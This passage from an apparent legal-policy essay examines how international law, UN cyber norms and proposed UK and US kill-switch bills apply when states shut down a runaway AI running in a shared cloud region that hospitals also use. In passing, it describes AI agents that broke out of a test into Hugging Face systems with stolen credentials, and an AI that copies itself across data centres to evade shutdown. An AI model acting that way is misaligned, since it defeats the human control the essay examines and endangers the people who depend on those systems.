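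Consent is the simplest of these. If the host state's government allows the acting state's engineers to disable servers in the region, the host cannot complain that they violated its sovereignty. But the permission covers only what the host agreed to. If it agreed to let them isolate 400 servers, closing the whole region would still be a breach. The cloud provider's cooperation may be essential in practice, but a company cannot consent on behalf of a state. In their 2021 commentary on norm (c), the UN experts wrote that a state that cannot deal with wrongful activity on its territory may seek assistance from other states or from companies.

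The host state also cannot consent for the third state. If a shutdown cuts off service to five hospitals across the border and harms their patients, the acting state needs the third state's agreement too, or some other legal basis. It might get one state's agreement by telephone, but if a hosting region serves hospitals in thirty countries, it will not get agreement from all of them in an afternoon. States that share hosting could agree in advance on who may order a shutdown and what notice the hospitals would get.

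### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state uses to press another state to stop breaking the law. Countermeasures are an attractive basis for cyber operations because they can justify "hack backs" into another country's systems, but the target state must first have committed a breach. In an AI emergency, no government directs the AI, and the host state may have done nothing beyond having a data centre on its territory. The 2021 United Nations report notes that an incident coming from a state's territory or infrastructure does not "of itself" make that state responsible for it.

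The acting state might still argue that the host has itself breached international law. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyber law by an international group of experts, states must take all feasible measures to end cyber operations from their territory that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. A host that knew about the AI, could isolate it and refused to do so would arguably violate this duty of due diligence. Arimatsu and Schmitt caution that the duty is controversial. Germany accepts that it applies to cyber operations, while Israel has said it sees too little state practice to support such a rule. A host without the technical means to stop the AI would not be in breach even if the duty applies, and it need not accept another state's offer to stop it.

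Even a proven breach by the host would justify only limited countermeasures. A countermeasure must be roughly proportionate to the harm already done. If the AI has so far damaged a few companies, cutting off seventeen hospitals would be excessive even if nothing less would stop the unlawful act. States also may not take countermeasures in anticipation of a breach, which is a serious limitation when the worst harm is still to come. Finally, a countermeasure must be directed at the responsible state. The third state has broken no rule, so the host's failure cannot excuse harm to the third state's patients.

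### The conditions for necessity

The plea of necessity suits an AI emergency better because it does not require anyone to have done wrong. The International Court of Justice recognised it as part of customary law in 1997. The 2015 UN report also uses the word "necessity", but it lists it with humanity, proportionality and distinction, which are principles of the law of war, so the word probably does not refer to this plea.

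Lahmann (2023) illustrates the idea with an invented case in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*. Malware causes dangerous pressure changes in a Norwegian gas pipeline, which may burst within hours. Specialists trace the malware to a server near Moscow and find that they could destroy the server remotely. Under the plea of necessity, Norway would not have to show that Russia was behind the malware or had neglected a duty to stop it. The same reasoning could apply to a runaway AI. But Lahmann's specialists cannot tell who owns the server or what its exact features are. If it belonged to a cloud provider, the plea would depend on whether a hospital was using it too, which the specialists would not know.

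Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may not rely on necessity unless it meets all the article's conditions.

The interest a government wants to protect must be essential. Arimatsu and Schmitt include health care, power, food and clean water, and say that the test is objective, so a government cannot satisfy it just by labelling something critical infrastructure. Protecting many lives from an AI would easily meet this condition, but stopping an AI from stealing a company's designs probably would not.

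The peril must also be grave and imminent. Mere possibility is not enough, but the International Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive. The *Tallinn Manual* experts added that a state may act when it is about to lose its last chance to prevent the harm. An AI that occupies 400 servers today and could be in ten data centres tomorrow might fit that description. Proving what it would do there is harder. A laboratory test in which a similar model wrote malware would show only that the danger was possible. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity* quotes the Dutch government's position that the damage must be "imminent and objectively verifiable" and that mere inconvenience is insufficient.

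The unlawful act must be the only way to avert the peril, and states have usually failed to show this. The International Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project it had agreed with its neighbour, and Israel's for the route of its barrier in the occupied Palestinian territory. A government must use a lawful alternative even if it costs more or is less convenient. Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that where several measures would work about equally well, the state must choose the one that does least harm to other countries. Closing the region would therefore fail this test if engineers could isolate the 400 servers. So would any operation from abroad if the host state was willing and able to do the work itself.

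Lahmann discusses an objection by the lawyers Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel. They point out that a complex crisis often requires several measures at once, and a tribunal that examines each measure separately will always find that it was not the only way. Lahmann thinks the problem is less serious for cyber incidents, which usually have a single source. An AI that had copied itself to four data centres would be an exception. Closing one data centre would achieve little unless the other three also closed, so a strict tribunal could reject each of the four closures. Judging them together would be more sensible.

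Lahmann advises governments to prepare a plan that moves from mild to more intrusive measures. A government would first disconnect or repair its own systems, and would normally notify the state where the activity originates before interfering with machines there. If it followed such a plan, he would give it the benefit of the doubt, even if a later investigation found that a milder measure would have worked. This seems fair to officials who have only a few hours to decide. It would also give governments a reason to write down, before an emergency, how they would move from isolating one account to shutting down a region.

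The plea also fails if the acting state contributed substantially to the emergency. The countries that are home to the leading AI companies are also likely to have the skills for a shutdown, and this condition could bar them from using the plea. No case has settled whether a government contributes to an emergency by letting a company release a dangerous system with little oversight. The *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that failing to protect one's own networks does not bar the plea. Lahmann disagrees, and would treat a state's compliance with norm (g), on protecting infrastructure, as one factor in deciding whether it contributed. By analogy, a court could ask whether the acting state had supervised its AI developers with reasonable care.

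Finally, some obligations exclude the plea of necessity altogether. The *Tallinn Manual* experts disagreed on whether necessity can ever excuse a use of force. Some of them thought that permanently disabling another country's systems could amount to force, even if nothing was physically destroyed. The acting state would therefore face less legal risk if it suspended the servers reversibly.

### Hospitals in the host state and the third state

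Article 25 also requires that the act not seriously impair an essential interest of a state to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. This condition creates the greatest difficulty for shared hosting. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, it applies even if the threat to the acting state is far greater than the harm to the others. Since they list health care as an essential interest, the acting state cannot protect its own patients by seriously impairing health care in the host state or the third state.

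If the acting state isolates only the 400 servers, and no hospital uses them, it should meet this condition in both countries. Closing the region for six hours is less certain to meet it, because the article refers to the interests of states, not those of individual hospitals. If the host state has 300 hospitals, the twelve that lose their systems are 4 per cent of the total, and the country's health care as a whole may not be seriously impaired if ambulances can take urgent cases elsewhere. But if the third state has only eight hospitals, losing the systems of five at once could be a national crisis. The acting state might then be excused towards the host but not towards its smaller neighbour.

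Counting hospitals may also be the wrong approach. The Cyber Law Toolkit quotes Germany's view that protecting citizens against serious physical harm is an essential interest of every state, whether or not critical infrastructure is targeted. Germany was describing the interest that an acting state may defend, but the host state could make the same argument. A few avoidable deaths in one intensive care unit might then defeat the plea of necessity. Arimatsu and Schmitt would resolve doubts about seriousness against the state pleading necessity.

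The acting state has two possible replies. The first is that the AI would have disabled the region anyway, so a six-hour closure leaves the seventeen hospitals better off and does not really impair anything. This is convincing if the AI threatens the hospitals, but if it threatens only the acting state's power grid, the hospitals gain nothing from the closure.

The other reply is that a court should weigh the harms against each other. The Commission's commentary refers to a "reasonable assessment of the competing interests", and Norway describes necessity as setting aside obligations "of lesser weight or urgency". Arimatsu and Schmitt accept that necessity involves balancing, but only until the other state's essential interests are seriously at risk. Their interpretation is closer to the article, which makes serious impairment a separate condition. The Czech, French and Dutch positions also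 treat such impairment as a limit.

In the hardest cases, the view that leaves everything to existing law may protect hospitals abroad more strictly than a near-absolute rule against disrupting hospitals. If a six-hour closure would spare a hundred hospitals in the acting state a week-long outage, the near-absolute rule could allow it. But on Arimatsu and Schmitt's reading, the plea of necessity would not cover the closure if it seriously impaired health care in the third state. The acting state would have to get the third state's consent, or first make sure that the five hospitals there could keep working.

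### Which governments accept necessity

By the Council of Europe's count, 35 states have published views on how international law applies in cyberspace. The Cyber Law Toolkit quotes eight that address necessity: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. All accept that the plea can apply to cyber operations. The latest of these statements dates from February 2024, so others may have joined them since. This is a small, mostly European group, and a government that has not mentioned necessity has neither accepted nor rejected it.

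Norway comes closest to describing a cross-border shutdown. It says that if someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an unlawful cyber operation, the injured state may under certain conditions "destroy or disrupt" that operation, even though this violates the third country's sovereignty. The example involves an internationally wrongful operation, and therefore a responsible state, but Norway's general definition covers any grave and imminent peril, "whether cyber in nature or not". Germany and the Netherlands say that a state may act before anyone has established where the threat came from, which could matter in an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

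Several of these governments are also cautious about necessity. Sweden expects that it will "only rarely be available", a phrase the International Law Commission also uses. The Czech Republic requires that there be no other real way to deal with the peril, and that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establish the peril.

The bluntest objection from a government came in 1998 and did not concern cyberspace. Britain warned, while the Commission was still drafting its articles, that the plea "would be open to very serious abuse", as Lahmann recounts. Schaller repeated the concern for cyber operations in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (2017), citing how fast incidents unfold and how hard it is to identify who is behind them. Both problems would probably be worse with an autonomous AI. Britain may also need the plea less than other countries do, because it does not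 accept that violating sovereignty in cyberspace is unlawful in itself. On its view, a brief shutdown abroad might not breach any obligation, and would then need no excuse.

### Whether an excused breach still violates norm (f)

A state that meets every condition of Article 25 may still violate norm (f). The article applies to acts "not in conformity with an international obligation", and norm (f) applies to activity "contrary to" a state's obligations. Read literally, these phrases describe the same thing. On that reading, a shutdown that needs the plea of necessity would violate the norm even though the acting state would not be responsible for a wrongful act.

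How much this matters depends on whether necessity is a justification or an excuse, which lawyers have long disputed. If it is a justification, the act is not wrongful in the circumstances. If it is an excuse, the act remains unlawful but the state escapes responsibility for it. Arimatsu and Schmitt find that the Commission's commentary does not settle the matter, although it sometimes leans towards excuse. The general sentence in the UN reports protects the shutdown if necessity is a justification, because the shutdown is then consistent with international law, but that protection is doubtful if necessity is only an excuse.

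The diplomats who wrote norm (f) probably did not have this distinction in mind. It would be strange for them to treat an act as a breach of a voluntary norm when binding law imposes no responsibility for it. The better reading is therefore that norm (f) does not cover the shutdown if the plea succeeds. But consent gives the acting state a simpler argument, because an operation within the limits of a state's consent violates no obligation to that state.

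The dispute would also affect any country that helped. A government facing an AI emergency might ask a more technically advanced ally to carry out the shutdown. The ally can probably assist lawfully if necessity justifies the act, but it may be responsible for its own part if necessity only excuses the state in danger.

### The charge that norm (f) is circular

Critics can object that the permissive reading makes norm (f) redundant. On that reading, the norm covers disabling a hospital's servers only when the law already forbids it, so states spent a year negotiating a recommendation to obey rules that already bound them.

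The 2015 report partly supports the critics. Its summary calls the rule on infrastructure "one important recommendation" and restates it without the reference to international law. Someone who read only the summary would think that states should never intentionally damage critical infrastructure. In 2021 the experts also called on states to "avoid and refrain from" any use of ICTs that is not in line with the norms, which would be an odd addition if the norms merely repeated the law.

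However, the permissive reading fits the wording better, because the strict reading also creates a redundancy. If norm (f) prohibited lawful shutdowns too, the words "contrary to its obligations under international law" would be redundant, and the general sentence about lawful action would be false. A summary is weak evidence against the full text of the norm, and governments have adopted the general sentence three times since.

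Supporters of this view can also explain what norm (f) adds. International law has no specific peacetime rule for power stations or hospitals, only general rules on sovereignty, intervention and force, and governments disagree about all of them. Norm (f) identifies one kind of unlawful conduct as particularly serious, which is the "additional specific guidance" the OEWG had in mind. It also serves as a standard for political judgment, a role that paragraph 32 of the 2025 United Nations report reaffirms. A government can publicly call a shutdown irresponsible without first proving a legal case in a court that may have no jurisdiction.

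Voluntary norms can also influence the law indirectly, by helping to define vague legal conditions. Lahmann uses norm (g) to judge whether a state contributed to its own emergency, and the commentary on norm (c) to support a duty to notify the state from which an attack comes. Norm (f) could do the same for Article 25, since the UN reports' emphasis on health care makes it harder for an acting state to deny that the loss of five hospitals was a serious impairment.

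These replies only partly answer the charge that norm (f) is empty, because governments that disagree about the law will also disagree about what the norm forbids. If Britain disabled a foreign data centre for six hours, it could say that it had breached no obligation and so had not violated the norm. The Czech Republic, which counts serious disruption of public health infrastructure as a violation of sovereignty, could say the opposite. Each would be applying the same words correctly, given its view of the law. The third state could still ask why nobody had warned its five hospitals, and the acting state would find that harder to answer with an argument about sovereignty.

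## The view that the host state should carry out the shutdown

Much of this legal difficulty disappears if the host state switches off the machines itself. A government has authority over data centres on its own soil, so it can order a provider to isolate servers or close a region without another state's permission. It can also make the provider reveal which customers are using which servers, which an outside state could otherwise learn only by breaking in. On this view, an outside government following the existing norms should notify the host, ask for help and leave the operation to the host. No government appears to have said this about a runaway AI, but the argument closely follows the UN experts' 2021 guidance on norms (c) and (h).

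### From notice to action

Under the 2021 United Nations report, an affected state should first notify the state from which the activity is coming. The host state should acknowledge receipt, which does not mean that it agrees with the message. The notice does not in itself imply that the host is responsible. These assurances matter because a government that fears admitting fault might otherwise stay silent while its lawyers study the message.

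The host should then make "every reasonable effort" to help establish whether a wrongful act has taken place. In an AI emergency, its officials would compare the network addresses the acting state has seen with the provider's records of who rented the servers, and check what the programs on those servers are doing. The experts did not expect any state to monitor everything on its networks. But once a host knows of a problem, or another state has notified it of one in good faith, it should take the "reasonably available and feasible steps" to deal with the problem.

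Those steps should be within the host's capacity and "proportionate, appropriate and effective". These requirements can conflict on shared hosting, where closing the region may be more effective than isolating the 400 servers but is less proportionate. The steps must also be consistent with domestic law, so if the host's law gives nobody the power to close a data centre, the norm does not create that power.

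Under norm (h), a host state that receives a request for help should work out quickly and openly whether it can do what the other state asks, and offer any practicable help. The experts did not expect it to "ensure a particular result or outcome", so a host that tries sincerely and fails has met the norm, even if the AI is still running. The experts also suggested standard templates, in which the host would state the timeframe, scope and terms of its help. A template for AI emergencies could usefully include a question about which hospitals depend on the machines.

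A state asking for help also has to know whom to call. The OEWG's Global Points of Contact Directory, launched in May 2024, lets governments list diplomatic and technical contacts. It partly addresses Grigsby's complaint about requests that nobody answered. But participation is voluntary, and the people listed may have no power over a data centre. A technical contact can understand the evidence but probably cannot give orders to a cloud provider. A diplomat may not understand the evidence but can reach a minister, so the acting state would do well to call both at once.

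Delay could make a targeted shutdown more likely to include a server that a hospital needs, because the AI may spread while the host checks the evidence. Suppose the AI in the scenario doubles the number of servers it occupies every two hours. If the host spends six hours checking, the AI will have gone from 400 servers to 3,200, or 6.4 per cent of the region's 50,000. After fourteen hours it could fill them all.

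### Whether a runaway AI's acts are "wrongful" or "malicious"

The procedure was designed for human attackers, and each norm contains a word that fits an AI badly. In norm (c) the word is "wrongful", because strictly only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act. The experts blurred this in 2021 by adding that a state should not let "another State or non-State actor" use ICTs on its territory to commit such acts. They seem to have wanted the norm to cover private attackers too, although a cautious government could say it covers them only when a state is behind them. A runaway AI is a harder case, because nobody is using it and the nearest human actor is an operator who has lost control.

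Norm (h) depends on the word "malicious", which the 2021 report does not define. If it refers to motive, a host state could argue that a program pursuing a badly specified goal is not malicious. METR found that the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, which would support this argument. But the company's staff faced stolen credentials and intruders in their systems, much as they would have in an attack by a criminal gang. The report also switches between "harmful" and "malicious" when describing threats to critical infrastructure, which suggests that it does not carefully distinguish motive from effect.

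A government that wants help has good reason to prefer the reading based on effects. But if it later disables foreign servers itself, its own well-meant operation could also count as malicious under that reading. It could argue that its operation differs because the AI acted without authorisation, but without the host's consent its own operation would be unauthorised too.

The norm also requires that the activity be "aimed at" another state's critical infrastructure. An AI that is quietly gathering computing power and has not yet attacked anything would not meet this condition. A possible fallback is norm (a), under which states should cooperate to prevent ICT practices that are "acknowledged to be harmful" or that may threaten international peace. It requires neither malice nor a wrongful act. Norm (a) is too general to specify next steps, but the acting state could invoke it and still use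 the steps that the experts described for norms (c) and (h). The norms do not prevent a host state from helping in a case that their wording does not quite cover.

### Shutdown powers proposed in Britain

A host state that is willing to carry out a shutdown still needs the power to do so under its own law. In 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed laws that show what such powers might look like.

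Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made the most direct British proposal in NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported on the campaign. The amendment, published by the UK Parliament as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow regulations giving a minister the power to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or only of the AI systems in it.

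The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk must have a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, severe and large-scale harm to human life, or significant damage to Britain's defence, security or intelligence capabilities. The test would be the same whether the AI was acting autonomously or a person was directing it.

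This threshold is lower than the one for the plea of necessity. That is easier to justify at home, where the minister answers to Parliament and the courts. Under NC12, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown direction, giving reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House. If an operator disobeyed, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. They would then have to tell the operator of its right to apply to the High Court, which could change or cancel the requirements or order compensation.

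NC12 would also require data centres that run AI to install the equipment needed to obey a direction, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. A host with these measures in place could answer a foreign request much faster than one that still had to find the right contact.

It is less clear that Britain could use the power to help another country. The first condition concerns "relevant" computer systems, which the Bill elsewhere links to activities that are essential in Britain. If an AI in a British data centre attacked only foreign hospitals, the minister might have no power to act, even at the other country's urgent request. A law meant to support norms (c) and (h) would have to cover victims abroad.

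The Commons debated a group of new clauses on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The shutdown power apparently did not survive that stage, because peers were still asking for one in September. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed his own version in the Lords. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that supporters there called such a power a "vital safety net". *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the response that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology, since a domestic shutdown power is little help to a hospital whose machines are in another country.

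The government rejected the idea on 11 September. In *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, Lloyd (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". The main reason, according to the BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) quotes a blunter version of the same point, about superintelligences created in the United States.

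This is a reasonable objection to a national ban on using a model. It is weaker against closing a building where a runaway AI is running, because the location of the machines matters a great deal in that case. But if the AI has copied itself to data centres in four countries, the government is partly right, because all four host states would have to act, and the AI could keep running if even one lacked the necessary powers.

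Ministers were open to some powers of this kind. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister give directions to certain providers of essential activities, goods or services when a supplier's products create such a risk. A direction could require the recipient to remove or disable goods or facilities, but it would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the minister would normally consult the recipient and the supplier first. If a cloud provider fell within the scheme, a minister could probably use it to have an AI system disabled, although the amendments do not seem designed for a runaway AI.

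On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it was meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow later. Smith's opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse, and complains that Parliament would have little time to examine it. Neither account describes a power to close a data centre, and as of December 2026 no power like Sobel's appears to have become British law.

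### The American AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is directed at AI companies, not data centres. The sponsor's text of 13 July would require a company to be able to stop its AI system running, cut off individual users and shut the system down altogether. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

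The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Office of Ted W. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as applying to AI that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's conditions are more specific. Unintended conduct by the AI counts if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, also counts, even if no one has died. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime, and it could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

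Two features would limit the bill's usefulness in an emergency like the one in the scenario. First, an incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a test. OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied, and the government could have replied that a test is no longer structured once the models are inside another company's servers. Second, the order goes to the company that operates the AI. If the AI is running on 400 servers that its developer does not control, the developer may be unable to switch it off, and the Secretary may not be able to order the cloud provider to act.

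The US House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July 2026, and it does not appear to have advanced since. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Hospitals that share the site

None of these texts gives firm protection to a hospital that uses the same data centre. Under NC12, large-scale disruption of essential services is a reason for a shutdown, but the minister does not have to consider whether the shutdown would itself cause such disruption. The minister could stop only the AI systems, but would not have to try this narrower option first. The right to go to court belongs to the "operator or provider", which may leave out a hospital that is only a customer. NC12's best protection for patients is probably indirect, since regular exercises might reveal which hospitals would lose their systems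 while there was still time to move those systems.

The American bill does more to address side effects. Officials writing the rules on shutdown capability would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require graduated measures, from slowing an AI system to moving operations that depend on it to a backup. But these duties apply to rule-making, not to emergency orders. An emergency order need only be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, and that wording does not mention harm to anyone else. The company would have to notify the AI's users where practicable, but not a hospital that shares a building with the AI and does not use it.

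The British government's amendments come closest to protecting such a hospital. A direction could require steps to reduce the impact on essential activities, such as giving the hospital time to transfer its records. However, the amendments define an essential activity as one that matters to the economy or daily life of the United Kingdom. In the scenario, a British minister could order protection for the twelve hospitals in the United Kingdom but would have no clear basis for protecting the five across the border.

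Some peers proposed changes that would have helped with the lack of information. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Kidron to let the regulator bring smaller data centres within the Bill after considering their customers and links with essential services. Baroness Harding proposed that a data centre's final incident report describe any known effects across borders. The report would help governments prepare for later emergencies, but it would normally arrive a month after the incident.

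### Domestic orders with effects abroad

The main weakness of leaving the shutdown to the host state is that its order may be lawful at home and still cut off patients in a country that had no part in the decision. Ordinary faults show how far an outage in one country can spread. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026) records a speaker describing how a fault in one of Amazon's American data centres in October 2025 took down online services around the world.

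Norm (f) applies to the host's order only if the order is "ICT activity", a term that the 2021 experts did not define. A ministerial order to close a data centre resembles ordinary regulation, and nobody would call it a cyber operation if an inspector closed one because of faulty fire alarms. But carrying out the order in a cloud region usually means sending commands over a network. The norm also covers activity that a state "knowingly" supports, and a government that compels a company to disable servers is at least knowingly supporting that activity.

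It seems better to treat any order meant to disable computers as ICT activity, whatever its method, and then to ask whether it breaches international law. If the test depended only on method, a software command that stopped 400 servers would fall under the norm, but cutting the power to all 50,000 would not, so a government could avoid the norm by choosing the cruder option.

A host state's shutdown order would usually not breach its obligations under international law. A state has no general duty to keep data centres open for foreign customers, although a treaty or an agreement between health services might create one. The argument that harming patients abroad breaches sovereignty is weak here, because the host only stops providing a service from its own territory and does not enter anyone else's systems. Norm (f) would therefore rarely prohibit the order, even if the same outage would violate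 the norm when a foreign government caused it by breaking in.

Paragraph 46 of the 2021 United Nations report goes further than the norm itself by recommending oversight of ICT activity. If a compulsory shutdown is ICT activity, that oversight should cover it, and the host state's shutdown law should provide for a review of the effects abroad. NC12 provides oversight through a report to Parliament and access to the High Court, but neither requires anyone to consider foreign patients.

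Under paragraph 49, states that host infrastructure serving a region or the wider world "could encourage cross-border cooperation" with its owners and operators, and develop procedures for detecting and limiting incidents. The wording is weak, and the experts were thinking of outside threats, not of shutdowns by the host, but the same preparations would be useful for both. A host could ask each large provider to keep an up-to-date list of foreign hospitals and a contact in each country, and to rehearse moving their systems to another region. If a rehearsal showed that the five hospitals needed three hours to switch over, the minister would know how much warning to give them.

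Warning a foreign government may itself require legal authority. Telecompaper reported that the British government wanted to limit international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. There are good security reasons for this limit, but a state outside those groups might receive less information, or receive it later, unless ministers could use another channel.

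### Hosts that cannot act, act too slowly or refuse

The simplest case is a host state that lacks the necessary skills but wants help. It can bring in the acting state's engineers and direct their work, deciding which servers they touch and insisting that its twelve hospitals move first. It would be wise to put those limits in writing, because a government that depends on foreign experts may struggle to tell whether they have done more than it asked.

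A slow host is a harder problem, because the guidance calls for timely replies but sets no deadline. A host that acknowledges the notice within an hour and then takes two days to check the evidence has arguably followed every step. The acting state can shorten the wait by sending evidence the host can verify, such as server addresses and times, instead of a secret intelligence assessment. It can also ask for a temporary measure that would do little harm if the warning were wrong, such as preventing the suspect accounts from renting more servers.

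If the host is slow to act and the cloud provider has its headquarters in the acting state, the government there may also be able to order the company to disable servers abroad. The British amendments would expressly allow directions about things done in "a place other than the United Kingdom", and the American bill does not limit its orders to AI running on American soil. This could be very fast, since the company already has access to the servers. But the host could fairly object that another state's minister was deciding what happened to machines in its territory and to its patients, and its own law might forbid the company to comply. The acting state should still notify the host first.

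The host state can sometimes reasonably refuse. It may doubt the evidence, or suspect that the acting state wants to damage a competitor's AI industry. It may also believe the warning but conclude that closing the region would kill more of its patients than the AI would. The host has considerable discretion to refuse under the norms, since it is expected to take reasonable steps but not to obey the acting state. When states disagree, the experts recommended consultation and other peaceful means.

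If the host refuses for poor reasons, the acting state can criticise it publicly, offer to pay for moving the hospitals' systems, or ask other governments to press it. A refusal would strengthen a later plea of necessity by helping to show that no lawful alternative was left. It would not help the third state, which may never have received the request. An acting state that expects a refusal should therefore contact the third state at the same time as the host, so that the five hospitals can start preparing while the acting state and the host argue.

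## Whether shared hosting counts as critical infrastructure

If the host state refuses to shut down the AI system and the acting state disables the servers itself, the host will probably accuse it of attacking critical infrastructure. Norm (f) covers only critical infrastructure, so the accusation depends on whether a data centre that rents out computing counts. Someone who holds that hospitals are off limits will say that it does, because patients depend on it. A government that relies on the norm's exact wording can reply that the data centre isn't on the host's list of critical infrastructure, though those who would leave the shutdown to the host can point out that the host wrote that list.

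### Each state's own list

The host state decides what is on its list of critical infrastructure because, under paragraph 44 of the 2021 United Nations report, each state "determines which infrastructures or sectors it deems critical within its jurisdiction". In paragraph 17 of the 2025 United Nations report, states called this "each State's prerogative". The reports set no minimum for these lists, so the same kind of building could be critical infrastructure in one country and an ordinary business in another.

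*Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) records a proposal early in the 2021–2025 talks to delineate the term "critical infrastructure", which other delegations contested. In 2024 the group's text began to distinguish critical infrastructure from "critical information infrastructure", which usually means the computer systems and networks that other vital services depend on. A cloud region fits that description well, but the group did not define the difference between the two terms.

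Norm (f) mentions only critical infrastructure, but paragraph 34 of the 2025 report also mentions critical information infrastructure when it describes the harm that damage to either can cause. States therefore seem to think the norm's purpose extends to both, although the paragraph does not reword the norm.

The phrase "within its jurisdiction" means that the third state in the scenario can list its five hospitals as critical infrastructure but not the foreign cloud region that runs their records. Only the host state can list that region, and it may have no particular reason to think about another country's patients.

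To shield its AI industry, a host state could also make its list too broad by declaring every data centre critical, including those that support no essential service. Other governments have good reason to respect a list published before an emergency, but they would be right to give less weight to an entry added just after a foreign request for a shutdown.

### Protection through the hospital

A region missing from the host's list can still have some protection, because norm (f) covers impairment as well as damage. A hospital that can't open its records is impaired even if nobody has touched its own computers. This argument depends only on hospitals being critical, which governments can hardly deny after the 2021 reports.

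Designation and dependence can lead to different results. Suppose the seventeen hospitals use 500 of the region's 50,000 servers and the AI uses 400 others. Disabling those 400 would not interrupt any hospital's service. If the host has designated the region, it can still object to deliberate interference with critical infrastructure, but the objection is weak because the AI had already taken over those machines. Closing the whole region would also disable the hospitals' 500 servers, so the third state could object on behalf of its five hospitals whether or not the host has designated the region.

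If every hospital has a working copy elsewhere and switches to it in time, no hospital loses service. The closure could then count as affecting critical infrastructure only if the host itself has been designated as such. Whether or not hospitals lose service, the norm's other conditions, including the one about international law, would still have to be met.

Paragraph 45 of the 2021 report does not include data centres or cloud services in its examples of critical sectors. The report says the term may also cover infrastructure that serves several states, such as the technical systems that keep the internet available, and that such infrastructure can be critical to health. A cloud region used by hospitals in two countries provides this kind of cross-border service, though the internet as a whole would keep working if the region closed. The report also says that states may designate other infrastructure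 as critical. The host state therefore has good grounds to designate the region, but paragraph 45 does not itself make the region critical infrastructure.

### Data centres as "vulnerable" systems

Paragraph 20 of the 2025 report does describe data centres and cloud services as "increasingly vulnerable to malicious ICT activity which may have widespread consequences". A host could cite this to show that all UN member states recognised how much damage the loss of a data centre can do. A state that acted against a data centre could hardly claim afterwards that the wider effects were unforeseeable.

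However, the paragraph does not make data centres critical infrastructure. It is in the report's chapter on threats, not the one on norms, and the sentence that mentions data centres also lists firewalls, routers and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with network connections), not all of which are critical infrastructure. The sentence is also about malicious activity, so it has little bearing on a shutdown meant to protect people. States could have settled the status of data centres three paragraphs earlier, but there they confirmed that each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical.

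### National practice

Britain has been unusually clear that data centres are critical infrastructure. Its government designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). With the designation, the government promised the industry more support in a crisis but put no new legal duties on operators. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which MPs tried to attach a shutdown power, would add such duties. As introduced in November 2025, it covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Britain has about 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

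The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 lists cloud and data-centre providers among its "sectors of high criticality", alongside health care. The directive regulates how companies secure their systems and report incidents. An EU member could reasonably cite it to tell foreign governments which facilities to leave alone, although it was not written for that purpose. Its preamble excludes data centres that a company operates for its own use, so an AI developer's private training site may fall outside the category.

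The US list of critical infrastructure sectors, which the White House retained in April 2024, includes health care, communications and information technology. It has no separate sector for data centres. A large cloud region would presumably fall under information technology, but the sectors are too broad to show whether the US government considers a particular site critical.

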